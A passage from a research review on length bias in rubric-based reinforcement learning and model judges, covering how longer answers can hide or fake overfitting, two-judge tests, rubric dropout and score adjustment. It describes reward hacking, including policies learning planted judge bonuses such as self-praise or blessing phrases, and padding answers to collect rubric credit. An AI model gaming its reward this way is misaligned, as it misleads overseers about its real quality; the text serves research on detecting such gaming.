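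This argument is partly convincing, because Luna's average score rose from 0.790 at low effort to 0.934 at high effort while its answers stayed nearly the same length. Answers can improve without getting longer, and the judges' scores reflected the improvement.

The comparison between the two models is much less informative, because one wrote all the short answers and the other wrote all the long ones. The gap between their scores combines any effect of length with any difference in content quality. If Sonnet's extra 290 characters raised its score by 0.05, but its answers would otherwise have scored 0.043 below Luna's, the averages would be exactly those that Lin found. A content gap of 0.043 is plausible, since changing the effort setting alone moved Luna's score by more than three times as much.

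A fairer test would have the same model write at different lengths, as Zhao and colleagues did in the study described earlier. The median length rose from 506 characters for concise answers to 1,905 for detailed ones with one model, and from 824 to 2,519 with the other. Scores rose with length for both models. Differences between models can't explain that increase, but the detailed answers also had more content.

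The two results from the examination study are also harder to reconcile than they first appear. Suppose all three of Sonnet's answers to a question are longer than all three of Luna's. If the two models rank equally well on that question, the rank correlation between length and score can't exceed about 0.5. A median of 0.6 or more would then mean that Sonnet usually ranked higher. For the averages to be nearly equal, Luna would have had to win by wide margins on a few questions, which could be enough to decide a comparison based on only 24.

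A blank answer sheet may explain the correlation. The judges graded this sheet, which always scored zero, and a sheet with the official answers. Lin excludes both from the statistics on agreement between judges but doesn't specify whether the length correlation excludes them too. Including the blank sheet would produce a correlation of around 0.6 even if all six written answers tied. In that case, the correlation would provide almost no evidence about how length relates to score among real answers.

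The exam rubrics also gave longer answers few chances to earn extra points. Six of the 24 questions had no written criteria and another twelve had only one, while the car-accident rubric discussed earlier has 32. When Lin removed the criteria from twelve of the questions but kept any official answer, agreement between judges hardly changed (0.880 before and 0.888 after), so the judges seem to have relied mainly on the official answers. A judge that compares an answer with a key may well ignore surplus words, whereas one that checks 30 separate items has many more chances to find something worth a point.

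Finally, nobody had trained either model to raise its score on these rubrics. Such training reinforces additions that earn points, whereas ordinary wordiness has no particular connection to the criteria. Lin's finding that a wordier model gained almost no advantage can therefore be correct for models without this training, but we can't infer from it how much a trained policy gains from length.

### When rubric training shortens answers

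Rubric training doesn't always lengthen answers. In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) reduced the rubrics that physicians had written for one part of HealthBench to 29 general criteria, such as not inventing clinical information. For each question, a model selected the relevant criteria, 11.5 on average, and training rewarded answers for meeting them. The average answer shrank from 683 tokens to 364. The starting length wasn't extreme, since 683 tokens is about 2,700 characters, not far above the base model's average in the main medical study.

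Several features of the method could explain the change. One of the 29 criteria is that the answer should not be long, redundant or verbose, which directly rewards cutting text. The researchers also put the selected criteria in the policy's prompt during training, which made it less useful to cover every topic that might earn a point. The training questions came from health-data tasks, such as rewriting a clinical note, where extra material is often an error.

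In the comparison runs, training on the physicians' original rubrics also shortened answers, to 425 tokens, so the general criterion about verbosity is probably not the only cause. Training on five broad qualities, such as accuracy and completeness, shortened them only to 601 tokens. The researchers didn't test removing the verbosity criterion alone or hiding the rubric alone, so the contribution of each feature is unknown.

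Shorter answers can be better. In one example, a user asks a model to put a brief account of a child's ear infection into the standard format for clinical notes. The original model adds examination findings that the user never mentioned, such as a bulging eardrum, and scores −0.25 on the physicians' rubric. The trained model gives only the reported facts, which makes its note shorter and more accurate, and scores 0.82.

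But Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues warn that short answers can still exploit a rubric. A policy might adopt stock phrases, add needless disclaimers, or focus on what the judge detects most easily and neglect clinical matters that are harder to detect. None of these takes many words. A sentence telling the user to see a doctor takes about ten, and it can earn the same credit whether or not the case calls for it.

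Their tests partly address this concern. The trained models did well on physician-written rubrics that had not supplied the reward, including one set from a separate benchmark. However, the new criteria were distilled from HealthBench's rubrics, so a habit that satisfies one set may also satisfy the other. They also didn't ask judges to compare the answers without a rubric, the test that revealed the decline in Mahmoud and colleagues' longer answers.

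## Do human and model judges prefer longer answers?

Some model judges prefer a longer answer even when the extra text is meant to add nothing, while others are nearly indifferent or slightly prefer the shorter one. Most model judges reward extra text that supplies missing information. A rubric-free judge's verdict on a rubric-trained model therefore depends partly on which model is judging and on its instructions about length. There is much less evidence about human readers.

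### Early findings

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) studied an older training method, in which a reward model learns from people's choices between answers and the policy is then trained to score well on it. Much of the rise in reward came from longer answers. Training with a reward based only on length reproduced most of the method's improvement over the starting model.

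In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) took 23 answers containing a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, and inserted the reworded copy before the original. As judges, GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 each preferred the padded answer in 91.3% of cases, while GPT-4, the strongest judge at the time, did so in only 8.7%.

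### What newer judges prefer

A judge may pick the longer answer because of its length or because of the information in the extra text. Even a judge that penalizes padding may rate a long answer highly if every part is useful. To tell these preferences apart, researchers need pairs of answers in which they control what the extra text contains.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, built such pairs for five judge models. In 50 pairs, one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and an unbiased judge was supposed to call a tie. The score for each judge is

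$$b=P(\text{prefers longer})-P(\text{prefers shorter})$$

so a judge that always picks the longer answer scores 1, and one that always picks the shorter answer scores −1. Soumik calculated a similar score for formatting, using pairs with the same content in plain prose and in markdown (headings, bullet points and bold text).

| Judge | Preference for the expanded answer | Preference for markdown |
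|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

According to one passage in the paper, all five models prefer concise answers, but the detailed results contradict this. Even Claude Sonnet 4's preference is uncertain. Its score amounts to a margin of six pairs out of 50, which could easily be chance unless it rated nearly all the remaining pairs as ties. The margins for Llama (22 pairs) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (20 pairs) are too large to attribute to chance.

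Soumik also created 25 pairs in which one answer was cut short, so the longer one was more complete. Each of the five judges chose the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 didn't favor the expanded answers, so this result is good evidence that they prefer more information, not length itself. It provides little evidence about Llama and Gemini, since a judge that always picked the longer answer would get a perfect score on this test. Their preference for expanded answers might also be partly a preference for information, if the expansions included explanations that the judges found useful.

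Judges can also err by favoring the more informative answer. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested models that judge answers to questions about images. In the original data, the more informative answer was the wrong choice in 32% of cases, and the judges' accuracy exceeded 65%. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, accuracy fell to slightly above chance. The judges had apparently been picking the more informative answer whether or not it was correct.

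Judges of text may not do this to the same degree, but the habit would matter when they judge rubric-trained policies. As described earlier, these policies tend to produce answers with more claims, including more false ones. A judge that counted claims without checking them would favor those answers.

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that 21 judges had almost no length preference on MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues' set of conversation questions. Its bias score, based on the difference in length between two answers, was below 0.011 for every judge and below 0.005 for 17 of them. These scores aren't comparable with Soumik's, because the two studies define bias differently and Soumik designed the answer pairs to keep the content the same. *Reliability without Validity* also warns against generalizing from one set of judging instructions and one bias measure.

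GPT-4o-mini had the highest score in that study, 0.010. Mahmoud and colleagues used the same model as their weak training judge, and the medical policy's answers grew to 4.1 times their original length. So training against a judge with almost no measured preference for length can still lead a policy to write much longer answers, probably because the judge gives credit for loose matches to the rubric.

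Judges that see the rubric also differ in how much credit they give longer answers. In one training run, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* halved the policy's token limit. Coverage fell by 2.8 points according to Doubao-lite, a model from the same family as the training judge, but by 0.7 points according to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the study's main evaluator. Doubao-lite may have given the longer answers too much credit, or DeepSeek-V4-Pro may have missed some of their content.

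Some judges therefore still prefer longer answers, but judges vary too much to assume that any given one does. Soumik's judges date from 2024 and 2025, so newer versions of the same models may behave differently.

### What human readers prefer

There is little direct human evidence on this question. Mahmoud and colleagues and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* both used model judges to compare whole answers. Mahmoud and colleagues asked medical and science experts only whether answers met individual criteria. With around 3,200 expert labels per field, they found that their judge panel agreed with the experts about as well as human graders agree with one another. In *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026), another study of medical rubric training, two experts rated the quality of the criteria. None of this work shows whether a doctor would choose a trained model's 5,800-character answer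 over the base model's 2,100-character one.

The experts in Goel and colleagues' study compared whole answers and usually preferred the rubric-trained model's research plans, but training had limited the length of those plans. How experts would react to answers three or four times as long is unknown.

Model judges are a poor substitute for this missing evidence, because they can exaggerate preferences that people barely have. Soumik asked two people to compare 30 of the pairs that differed only in formatting. On average they preferred markdown 57% of the time, while four of the five model judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time and the fifth, GPT-4o, preferred it 53% of the time. The human sample is too small for a precise estimate, but the gap is wide for most of the judges. Soumik didn't run the same check for length.

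Formatting could also distort comparisons between a base model and a rubric-trained one. Rubrics often award points for style and organization, so the trained model may use more headings and lists as well as more words. A judge like Gemini 2.5 Pro might score such an answer higher for either reason, while Claude Sonnet 4 might raise the score for formatting and lower it for length.

### What the instructions tell a rubric-free judge

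Removing the rubric doesn't make a judge neutral about length, because the judge still needs instructions about what counts as a better answer. Mahmoud and colleagues asked their judges to rate completeness, factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and safety from 1 to 7, and then to give an overall score that didn't have to be the average. Extra text can raise the completeness rating, but padding lowers the conciseness rating and possibly the relevance rating, since the description of a middling relevance score also mentions padding.

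The last instruction to judges is to count false claims. An answer that "lists many items but gets several wrong" should score below a shorter, fully accurate one. Rubric training tends to produce answers much like the longer one.

These requests are reasonable in medicine, but equally sensible instructions that put more weight on thoroughness could produce a smaller majority for the base model, or perhaps none. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't repeat the comparison without the passages on length, so the size of the passages' effect is unknown.

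The three judges' separate ratings suggest that more than conciseness influenced their verdicts. GPT-5.4 lowered its conciseness rating the most, by 3.13 points, but Gemini 3 Pro lowered its overall rating the most, by 1.39 points compared with GPT-5.4's 0.94. Gemini 3 Pro also raised its completeness rating the least (0.58 points) and lowered its factual correctness rating the most (1.11 points). Three judges are too few to estimate how much each quality affected the verdicts.

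*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gave its judges a milder instruction. They considered, in order, whether an answer addressed the question, suited the person asking, was accurate, and, last, avoided unnecessary length. Each judge had to decide how much length was necessary and how heavily to penalize the rest.

### Judges with the same instructions can disagree

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gave those instructions to DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna. The table shows how often each judge chose the untrained model over the standard rubric-trained one, averaged over three training runs. It counts only decided pairs, in which the judge made the same choice with the answers in either order.

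| Domain | DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model | GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

In science, the two judges reached opposite conclusions about which model was better, but the split is somewhat less extreme than it looks from the percentages because GPT-5.6-luna often failed to decide. Out of 300 pairs, it chose the untrained model in 151 and the trained model in 15, and was undecided in 134. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model in 3 and the trained model in 262, and was undecided in 35.

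DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred padded answers even though it could identify the padding. It also applied the redundancy check described earlier to the same science answers. Among the pairs in which it had preferred the trained model, that model's answers passed the check at most 1% of the time, while the untrained model's passed 35% to 42% of the time.

The study explains the disagreement by saying that only DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the fuller answers to be worth their length. This is well supported for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but the study doesn't give the same breakdown for GPT-5.6-luna, which might also have marked the answers down for something else, such as a poorer fit to the user's request. If completeness is the reason, the judges would still disagree even if they read the answers more accurately, because the instructions never specify how much padding to tolerate in exchange for a fuller answer.

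GPT-5.6-luna favored the untrained model more than DeepSeek-V4-Pro did in every domain. But it didn't consistently penalize length or training, since both judges chose the trained model in nearly every decided pair in the writing domain.

In medicine, the judges also disagreed on whether the untrained model was better than a policy the researchers trained with their alternative reward, which groups related criteria and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets all of them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model in 33.1% of decided pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna chose it in 80.2%. A study using only one of these judges would have reported a clear improvement or a clear decline, depending on the judge.

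Averaging the judges' results would hide their disagreement. In science, the average is about 46%, which looks like a near tie even though neither judge's result was close to one. Reporting each judge separately at least shows that the conclusion depends on the judge.

### Counting how often the longer answer wins

Researchers can look for a length preference by counting how often a judge picks the longer answer. They need only the verdicts and the answer lengths, so they can use comparisons they have already made.

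Zhu and colleagues checked for length bias in a judge they used in medical training. Sometimes all eight of the policy's answers to a question earned the same reward, which gave GRPO nothing to learn from. In those cases, another judge, Qwen3-32B, compared the answers in pairs, and its choice counted only if it stayed the same when the order was reversed. The longer answer won 60 of 120 accepted choices, and the researchers concluded that the judge did not systematically favor longer or shorter answers. When they used GPT-5.1 instead, the longer answer won 47.27% of the time.

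This result is reassuring, but the conditions were unusual. The judge saw the rubric, and its instructions said that a longer answer is not better unless it is more correct. Both answers in each pair had the same reward, so any extra text had earned no additional credit overall. Two answers from one policy to the same question also probably differ much less in length than an answer from a base model and one from a trained model.

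The judge compared 3,388 pairs and called 2,923 of them equal. Its choice changed with the order of the answers in 314 pairs, and its output was unusable in 31. That left 120 accepted choices, or 3.5% of the total. With a sample that small, the longer answer's true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 41% to 59%.

An even split wouldn't prove neutrality even in a very large sample, because length and quality may be related. Let $q$ be the share of pairs in which the longer answer is really better. Suppose a neutral judge identifies the better answer with probability $a$, whichever one is longer. The longer answer then wins with probability

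$$W=qa+(1-q)(1-a)$$

The first term covers pairs in which the longer answer is better and the judge picks it, and the second covers pairs in which the shorter answer is better but the judge picks the longer one. The result is one half only if $q$ is one half or the judge is guessing. If padding and errors make the longer answer worse in most pairs, a competent neutral judge should pick it less than half the time.

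The following invented example has 100 pairs, with the longer answer better in 30 and the shorter answer better in 70.

| Judge | Correct when the longer answer is better | Correct when the shorter answer is better | Wins for the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral and accurate | 27 of 30 | 63 of 70 | 34 |
| Favors longer answers | 30 of 30 | 50 of 70 | 50 |
| Guesses | 15 of 30 | 35 of 70 | 50 |

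Counting how often each judge picks the longer answer makes the neutral, accurate judge look biased against length. The biased judge picks the longer answer half the time, as a judge that guesses would on average, so the count can't distinguish the two.

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* uses a more informative measure, which is the judge's accuracy when the correct answer is longer minus its accuracy when the correct answer is shorter. The difference is +29 percentage points (100% minus 71%) for the biased judge in the table and zero for the other two. But researchers must know which answer is better, so they need trustworthy labels or specially constructed pairs.

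Counting how often the longer answer wins is least useful for comparing a base model with its rubric-trained version. If the trained model's answer is nearly always longer, this count is almost the same as the trained model's number of wins, so it adds almost no information. Comparing pairs of answers from the same model avoids this problem, though length and quality can still be related within those pairs.

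### Planting a known preference in the judge

Researchers could avoid some of this ambiguity by building a length preference into a training judge and watching how a policy responds. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) describe CHERRL, a test environment they created for such experiments. One judge scores each answer against the rubric, and a second adds a bonus of 0.5 if it finds a chosen feature. They tested preferences for specific words, a fixed format, blessing phrases, and praise of the answer itself, but not for length.

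They trained Qwen3-4B with each bonus on two sets of tasks, one medical and one on instruction following. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to collect the bonus while its score from the ordinary judge leveled off or fell. How soon this happened depended on whether the feature was already associated with good answers early in training. They measured this association with an odds ratio, which is above 1 if successful answers contain the feature more often than unsuccessful ones. In the medical runs, self-praise had a ratio of 0.57 and took 460 steps to emerge as an exploit, while blessing phrases had a ratio of 1.02 and took 68.

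If length follows the same pattern, a policy would probably learn a judge's length preference early. Longer answers to the same question tend to meet more criteria, so length should have a ratio above 1. A model also needs no new skill to write more. This prediction comes from six runs with other features, and a run with a planted length bonus would test it.

An investigator who notices only that answers are getting longer can also miss the preference behind the growth, as one run illustrates. Wang and colleagues planted a bonus for certain words, apparently including "empower," and gave the training logs to several automated detectors without revealing the bonus. One detector, based on Claude Sonnet, described the exploit as length inflation built around "empower," while another, based on Claude Haiku, called it "length optimization." These descriptions are not measurements of length, but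 they suggest that the answers grew as the policy added the rewarded words.

CHERRL gives another reason to doubt that rubric-free judges are neutral. A model trained on instruction following with a bonus for self-praise scored 23.7 on a strict instruction-following test, compared with 33.3 for a model trained without the bonus. But the self-praising model scored higher on Arena-Hard, where a model judge compares whole answers without a training rubric, at 10.5 compared with 8.5. Wang and colleagues suggest that such exploits can match the judge's preferences. The two-point difference on Arena-Hard comes from single training runs, so it may be partly chance.

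## How can length hide overfitting or produce a false sign of it?

Suppose rubric training makes two policies' answers 1,500 characters longer on average. On a 100-point scale of true quality, the first policy's answers improve by 5 points and the second's get 5 points worse. Nobody can observe true quality directly, so a researcher grades both policies before and after training with a held-out rubric and a rubric-free judge. The rubric adds 3 points for every extra 500 characters, whatever the text contains, while the judge deducts 4 points for the same increase.

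| Policy | True change | Change on the held-out rubric | Change with the rubric-free judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved | +5 | 5 + 9 = **+14** | 5 − 12 = **−7** |
| Worsened | −5 | −5 + 9 = **+4** | −5 − 12 = **−17** |

The second policy's decline doesn't show on the held-out rubric, where its score rises by 4 points. A researcher who saw only that gain would conclude that the benefits of training had carried over to new criteria. The judge's scores would lead to the opposite mistake, because the first policy loses 7 points and looks overfitted even though its answers are better.

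Both policies score higher on the rubric and lower with the judge, which researchers often take as a sign of overfitting. Here that pattern appears whether the answers improved or got worse. For each policy, the two results are 21 points apart because length adds 9 points on the rubric and subtracts 12 with the judge, so the size of the gap provides no information about quality.

The same calculation applies to any rubric or judge that responds to length at a steady rate:

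$$\text{measured change}=\text{true change}+b\times\frac{\text{added characters}}{500}$$

where $b$ is the number of points that 500 extra characters add or remove. With 1,500 added characters, this rubric hides any decline smaller than 9 points, and this judge makes any improvement smaller than 12 points look like a loss. Comparing the two policies with each other gives the correct 10-point difference on both measures, but only because they added the same amount of text.

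Wang and colleagues similarly describe a judge's score as the sum of true quality, a bias that depends on the answer, and random noise. They define reward hacking as training that increases the bias while true quality stays flat or falls. In the example, the length bias grows for both policies, so they differ only in the change in true quality, which nobody can observe.

A rate of 3 points per 500 characters is realistic for a rubric. Zhao and colleagues' estimate works out to 2.9, and the *KMed-31B Technical Report* uses 3.9 for HealthBench Hard, though such estimates also include the value of whatever the extra text contains. The judge's deduction is invented.

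If training shortens answers, both errors reverse. If the two policies had shortened their answers by 1,500 characters, the improved policy would have lost 4 points on the rubric, and the worsened one would have gained 7 points from the judge. Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues reported a cut nearly that large.

### A held-out rubric can reward length too

A policy that has learned to write more can gain points on any rubric that mostly lists things to include, even a held-out rubric whose particular criteria it can't have learned during training.

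Suppose the training and held-out rubrics both award 3 points per 500 characters. After training, a policy's answers are 1,500 characters longer, which adds 9 points to both scores, but they are 5 points worse in quality. The policy has also gained 2 points on the training rubric by learning a few of its specific items. Its score therefore rises by 6 points on the training rubric and 4 on the held-out one. The small gap suggests that most of the gain is real, even though the answers got worse. The gap doesn't reflect the effect of length, because the 9 points cancel when the researcher subtracts one gain from the other.

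Mahmoud and colleagues used HealthBench as a held-out rubric. The medical policy they trained with a strong judge improved from 21.2 to 30.8 on a 100-point scale, while its overall rating from rubric-free judges fell from 4.64 to 4.41 out of 7. Its answers also grew by 1,377 characters. If every 500 extra characters added 3 points, an invented rate, the growth alone would account for 8.3 of the 9.6 points gained.

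The score and the average length both rose at every checkpoint up to training step 375, then leveled off. A pure length effect would produce this pattern, but so would a policy that steadily added useful facts. The lower rating doesn't settle the question either, because the rubric-free judges also rated conciseness, which fell sharply. These results fit either of the invented policies.

An evaluation judge can also share the training judge's leniency. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used two judges to grade the same medical answers on both of its sets of criteria. Under DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is unrelated to the training judge, coverage rose 5.5 points and the score on the physician criteria fell 28.1 points, as described earlier. Under Doubao-lite, which is from the training judge's family, coverage rose 17.7 points and the physician score fell 8.2 points. A researcher using only Doubao-lite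 would have seen a large gain and a modest loss.

Scores on the physician criteria, which focus on the main decision, still fell under both judges. Changing the kind of criteria exposed the problem even with a judge close to the one used in training. A held-out rubric is therefore a stronger test when its criteria differ from the training rubric's in kind, not just in wording.

A result is also more convincing when it goes against the expected effect of length. Mahmoud and colleagues' other medical policy, trained with GPT-4o-mini, reached 29.3 on HealthBench at step 200 and fell to 27.7 by step 450. If its answers were still getting longer and the rubric rewards length, the true decline was larger than the measured 1.6 points.

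### A preference for the base model can be a false alarm

The judge's 7-point loss for the improved policy is just as hard to interpret without knowing $b$. If the judge deducts 4 points per 500 characters, the answers really improved by 5 points. If it deducts only 1 point, they got 4 points worse, and if length doesn't affect its scores, they got 7 points worse. As the previous section described, real judges differ even in whether they score longer answers higher or lower.

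*Reliability without Validity* measured almost no length preference in 21 judges and recommends that researchers stop prioritizing length bias when validating a judge under standard instructions for comparing answers. That advice may be reasonable for comparing ordinary models, but it is risky for comparing a base model with a rubric-trained one, because their answers can differ by thousands of characters and even a weak length preference could add up over that difference.

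*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows how much a single criterion can contribute to a measured decline. Besides the physician criteria, the study graded answers on four general ones: whether the answer addresses the main request first, fits the user's situation, includes only helpful material without repetition, and separates supported claims from uncertain ones. On science questions, the trained policy's average score on these four criteria fell by 12 to 13 points, depending on the training run.

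The pass rate for including only helpful material fell by about 35 points. The rate for fitting the user's situation fell by 14 to 18 points, and the rate for addressing the main request rose by 1. Each criterion counts for a quarter of the average, so the first accounts for roughly 9 of the 12 or 13 points lost. That part of the decline is a false sign of overfitting if readers of scholarly answers would welcome the extra material. The poorer fit to the user is harder to dismiss, since a long answer can still suit the person who asked.

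### Checking the judge beforehand may not help

The judge's accuracy on the base model's short answers may not carry over to the trained model's long ones, so measuring it before training may not solve the problem.

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) describes the general problem for judges that give pass or fail verdicts. Suppose a judge passes 90% of good answers and wrongly passes 20% of bad ones. If these rates are the same for the base and trained models, the measured difference between the models is 70% of the real one (90% minus 20%) and in the same direction. Now suppose half of the base model's answers are good, compared with 40% of the trained model's, but the trained model's bad answers are long and look thorough, so the judge passes 40% of them. The judge then passes 55% of the base model's answers and 60% of the trained model's, so a 10-point decline in good answers looks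 like a 5-point gain.

Li found errors of this kind in a study of successive versions of coding and customer-service agents, though the study did not examine answer length. In customer service, one judge reversed a nine-point difference between two agents because it penalized a procedural habit that the official score ignored. A judge that penalizes long answers could reverse a comparison in the same way.

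Two common safeguards don't catch such errors. Regrading a fixed set of old answers can reveal that the judge has changed, but not that it makes different mistakes on the new model's answers. Correcting the new model's score with error rates measured on the old model can make comparisons less accurate. In Li's main coding test, this correction increased the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

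The same gap exists in rubric research. Mahmoud and colleagues chose training judges that agreed well with the panel on the untrained model's answers. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, Doubao-lite passed 27.5% of the physician criteria that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed on the untrained model's answers, and 44% to 46% on the trained policies' answers. At least one judge's errors must have changed with the policy, although length may not be the reason.

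### The two-judge test in *Rubric Dropout*

Yang, Guo and colleagues designed their two-judge test to detect overfitting from how scores change during training. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. The test questions came from HealthBench Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science. The stronger judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini.

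With the largest model, the stronger judge's medical score fell from its peak of 31.2% near step 240 to an average of 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap between the judges grew from 29 points to 44. In science, the stronger judge's score fell from a peak of 67.5% to about 46%.

Their argument that a fixed bias could not produce this divergence is correct when the bias is a constant number of points. But a judge can also apply a fixed rule, such as deducting 4 points per 500 characters, whose effect grows as answers get longer.

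The improved policy from the first example shows how this can change the shape of a curve. Suppose the policy gains all 5 points of quality while adding its first 500 characters, and later text doesn't affect quality. For every 500 characters added, the training judge adds 3 points and the stronger judge deducts 4.

| Characters added so far | True change | Training judge | Stronger judge |
|---|---|---|---|
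| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 500 | +5 | +8 | +1 |
| 1,000 | +5 | +11 | −3 |
| 1,500 | +5 | +14 | −7 |

The training judge's score keeps rising while the stronger judge's score rises and then falls, even though neither judge's rule changed and the answers never got worse. The stronger judge's score starts falling once 500 more characters add less than 4 points of quality, so a peak is likely whenever a policy makes its easiest improvements first.

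Yang, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions would hold under a constant bias but not under one that depends on the kind of answer. They also avoid drawing conclusions from the size of the gap between the judges.

#### Could length explain the decline?

The stronger judge in the experiment checked criteria, unlike the invented judge that deducts points for length. If longer answers met more criteria here, as they usually do, length would have raised the stronger judge's scores, and the true decline would be larger than the measured one. Length could create a false decline only if the stronger judge missed content in long answers or graded them more harshly.

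The experiment doesn't show whether it did. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that stronger judges generally have less length bias but still have some.

At the invented deduction of 4 points per 500 characters, 375 extra characters would produce the 3-point decline in medicine, but the decline in science would require about 2,700. Length alone could therefore more easily explain the medical result.

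The paper's only length figure is that the standard policy's late science answers all reached the generation limit. Answers probably grew in medicine too, since Mahmoud and colleagues' answers more than doubled in length in both fields with the same training judge and rubric collection. But they used a different starting model, and their figures don't show whether answers in this experiment were still growing after step 240. Average lengths at each checkpoint would make the length explanation much easier to test.

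Yang, Guo and colleagues also found that the judges disagreed almost entirely in one direction. At step 600, the training judge passed 41.5% of medical criteria that the stronger judge failed, while the reverse happened for 2.5%. In science, the figures were 43.4% and 0.1%. This could mean that the training judge gives credit too easily, or that the stronger judge misses things in long text.

The second piece of evidence is the template-like text of the late answers, described earlier. The policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its word choices are, was also lower than in runs with the researchers' proposed remedy (0.295 compared with 0.347 in science). But entropy partly depends on length, because a long stretch of repeated headers is highly predictable. The templates are better evidence, since a reader can recognize an empty list without relying on either judge. The templates make real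 overfitting the most likely explanation, at least in science, though not for every point of the decline.

#### What dropping criteria changed

The paper is named after its remedy, which removes a random share of each rubric's criteria from the reward at every training step. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore earns points on only some steps. All 16 answers to a question are scored on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them, and testing always uses the full rubric. The table shows the stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600.

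| Field | Model size (parameters) | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine | 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medicine | 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science | 8 billion | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science | 4 billion | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science | 1.7 billion | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout mostly helped after the peak. The largest model's best medical score was about 31% with or without dropout. In science, the score later fell by 21.5 points without dropout and by 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Nearly every result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance, but none of the 12 dropout results is below the standard run's.

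Many rubrics repeat the same requirement, which weakens the method. For example, three criteria in the nursemaid's elbow rubric concern the upper age limit. If each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only one time in eight. Dropping similar criteria as a group increases this to one time in two, and doing so raised the stronger judge's scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

Length can confound these comparisons even when the same judge scores every run, because the runs may have produced answers of different lengths. If dropout left quality unchanged but made answers 750 characters shorter, a judge that deducts 4 points per 500 characters would score them 6 points higher, which is nearly the whole 7-point gain in science.

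The uneven gains are some evidence against this explanation. With half the criteria dropped, the largest model's pass rate in science rose by 14 points on criteria asking for comparisons and 12 on those asking for limitations, but by only 4 on those asking for examples. A judge that was just harsher on long answers would probably have marked all three down about equally. Truncation could still produce an uneven pattern, since writers often leave comparisons and limitations until the end.

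There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that dropout makes answers shorter. Yang, Guo and colleagues show that dropping each criterion with probability $f$ leaves an answer's average advantage over its batch unchanged, apart from a scaling factor that GRPO removes. What dropout adds is noise, with a variance of

$$f(1-f)\left(w_1^2d_1^2+w_2^2d_2^2+\cdots+w_n^2d_n^2\right)$$

where $w_1$ is the first criterion's weight and $d_1$ is the difference between the answer's result on it (1 or 0) and the batch average. Suppose two answers each lead their batch by 10 points, and take every nonzero $d$ as 1 for simplicity. When half the criteria are dropped, the variance is 25 for an answer whose lead comes from one 10-point criterion, but only 2.5 for an answer whose lead comes from ten 1-point criteria.

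Dropout should therefore discourage tricks that rely on a single criterion more than it discourages covering many small items. A long answer that collects points across the whole rubric keeps most of its advantage whichever criteria remain. The researchers present this calculation as motivation, not as an established explanation of their results, and it doesn't predict length directly.

### A warning sign that needs no outside judge

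Length can complicate detection even without a second judge. Mahmoud and colleagues proposed a signal based only on the policy's own probabilities. They show the policy the rubric, let it write answers, and then measure how likely it finds those answers with and without the rubric in view:

$$\text{gap}=\text{average log-probability per token without the rubric}-\text{the same average with the rubric}$$

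The gap is normally negative, and it moves toward zero as the policy learns to write the same answers without the rubric that it would write with the rubric. In the runs with a weak training judge, the gap stopped closing partway through training, near the point where the stronger panel's scores peaked. The training judge's own scores did not indicate this peak.

The gap might close simply because long, formulaic answers contain many predictable tokens. Mahmoud and colleagues reply that answers grew most in the weak-judge runs, where the gap stopped closing. This counts against the idea that more length always closes the gap, but it doesn't exclude an effect that reverses once answers become very long. The weak-judge runs also differed in how accurately the judge graded.

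## How is a score adjusted for length, and what does the adjustment assume?

Researchers adjust a score for length by estimating how many points length contributes and subtracting them. They can estimate this from the answers they are comparing or from separate tests on other models. Both approaches are less reliable when one model's answers are several times as long as the other's, as often happens after rubric training.

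### Adjusting a win rate

Dubois and colleagues built their adjustment for AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions. A judge model, given no rubric, compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. The score, called the win rate, is the average probability that the judge prefers the evaluated model's answer. Developers could raise a model's win rate just by prompting it for longer answers. The baseline, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, has a win rate of 50% against itself by definition, but this rose to 64.3% when the prompt asked for as much detail as possible and fell to 22.9% when it asked for concise answers.

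The adjustment uses logistic regression, a standard way to predict an outcome with two possible values. In simplified notation, the probability that the evaluated model wins is

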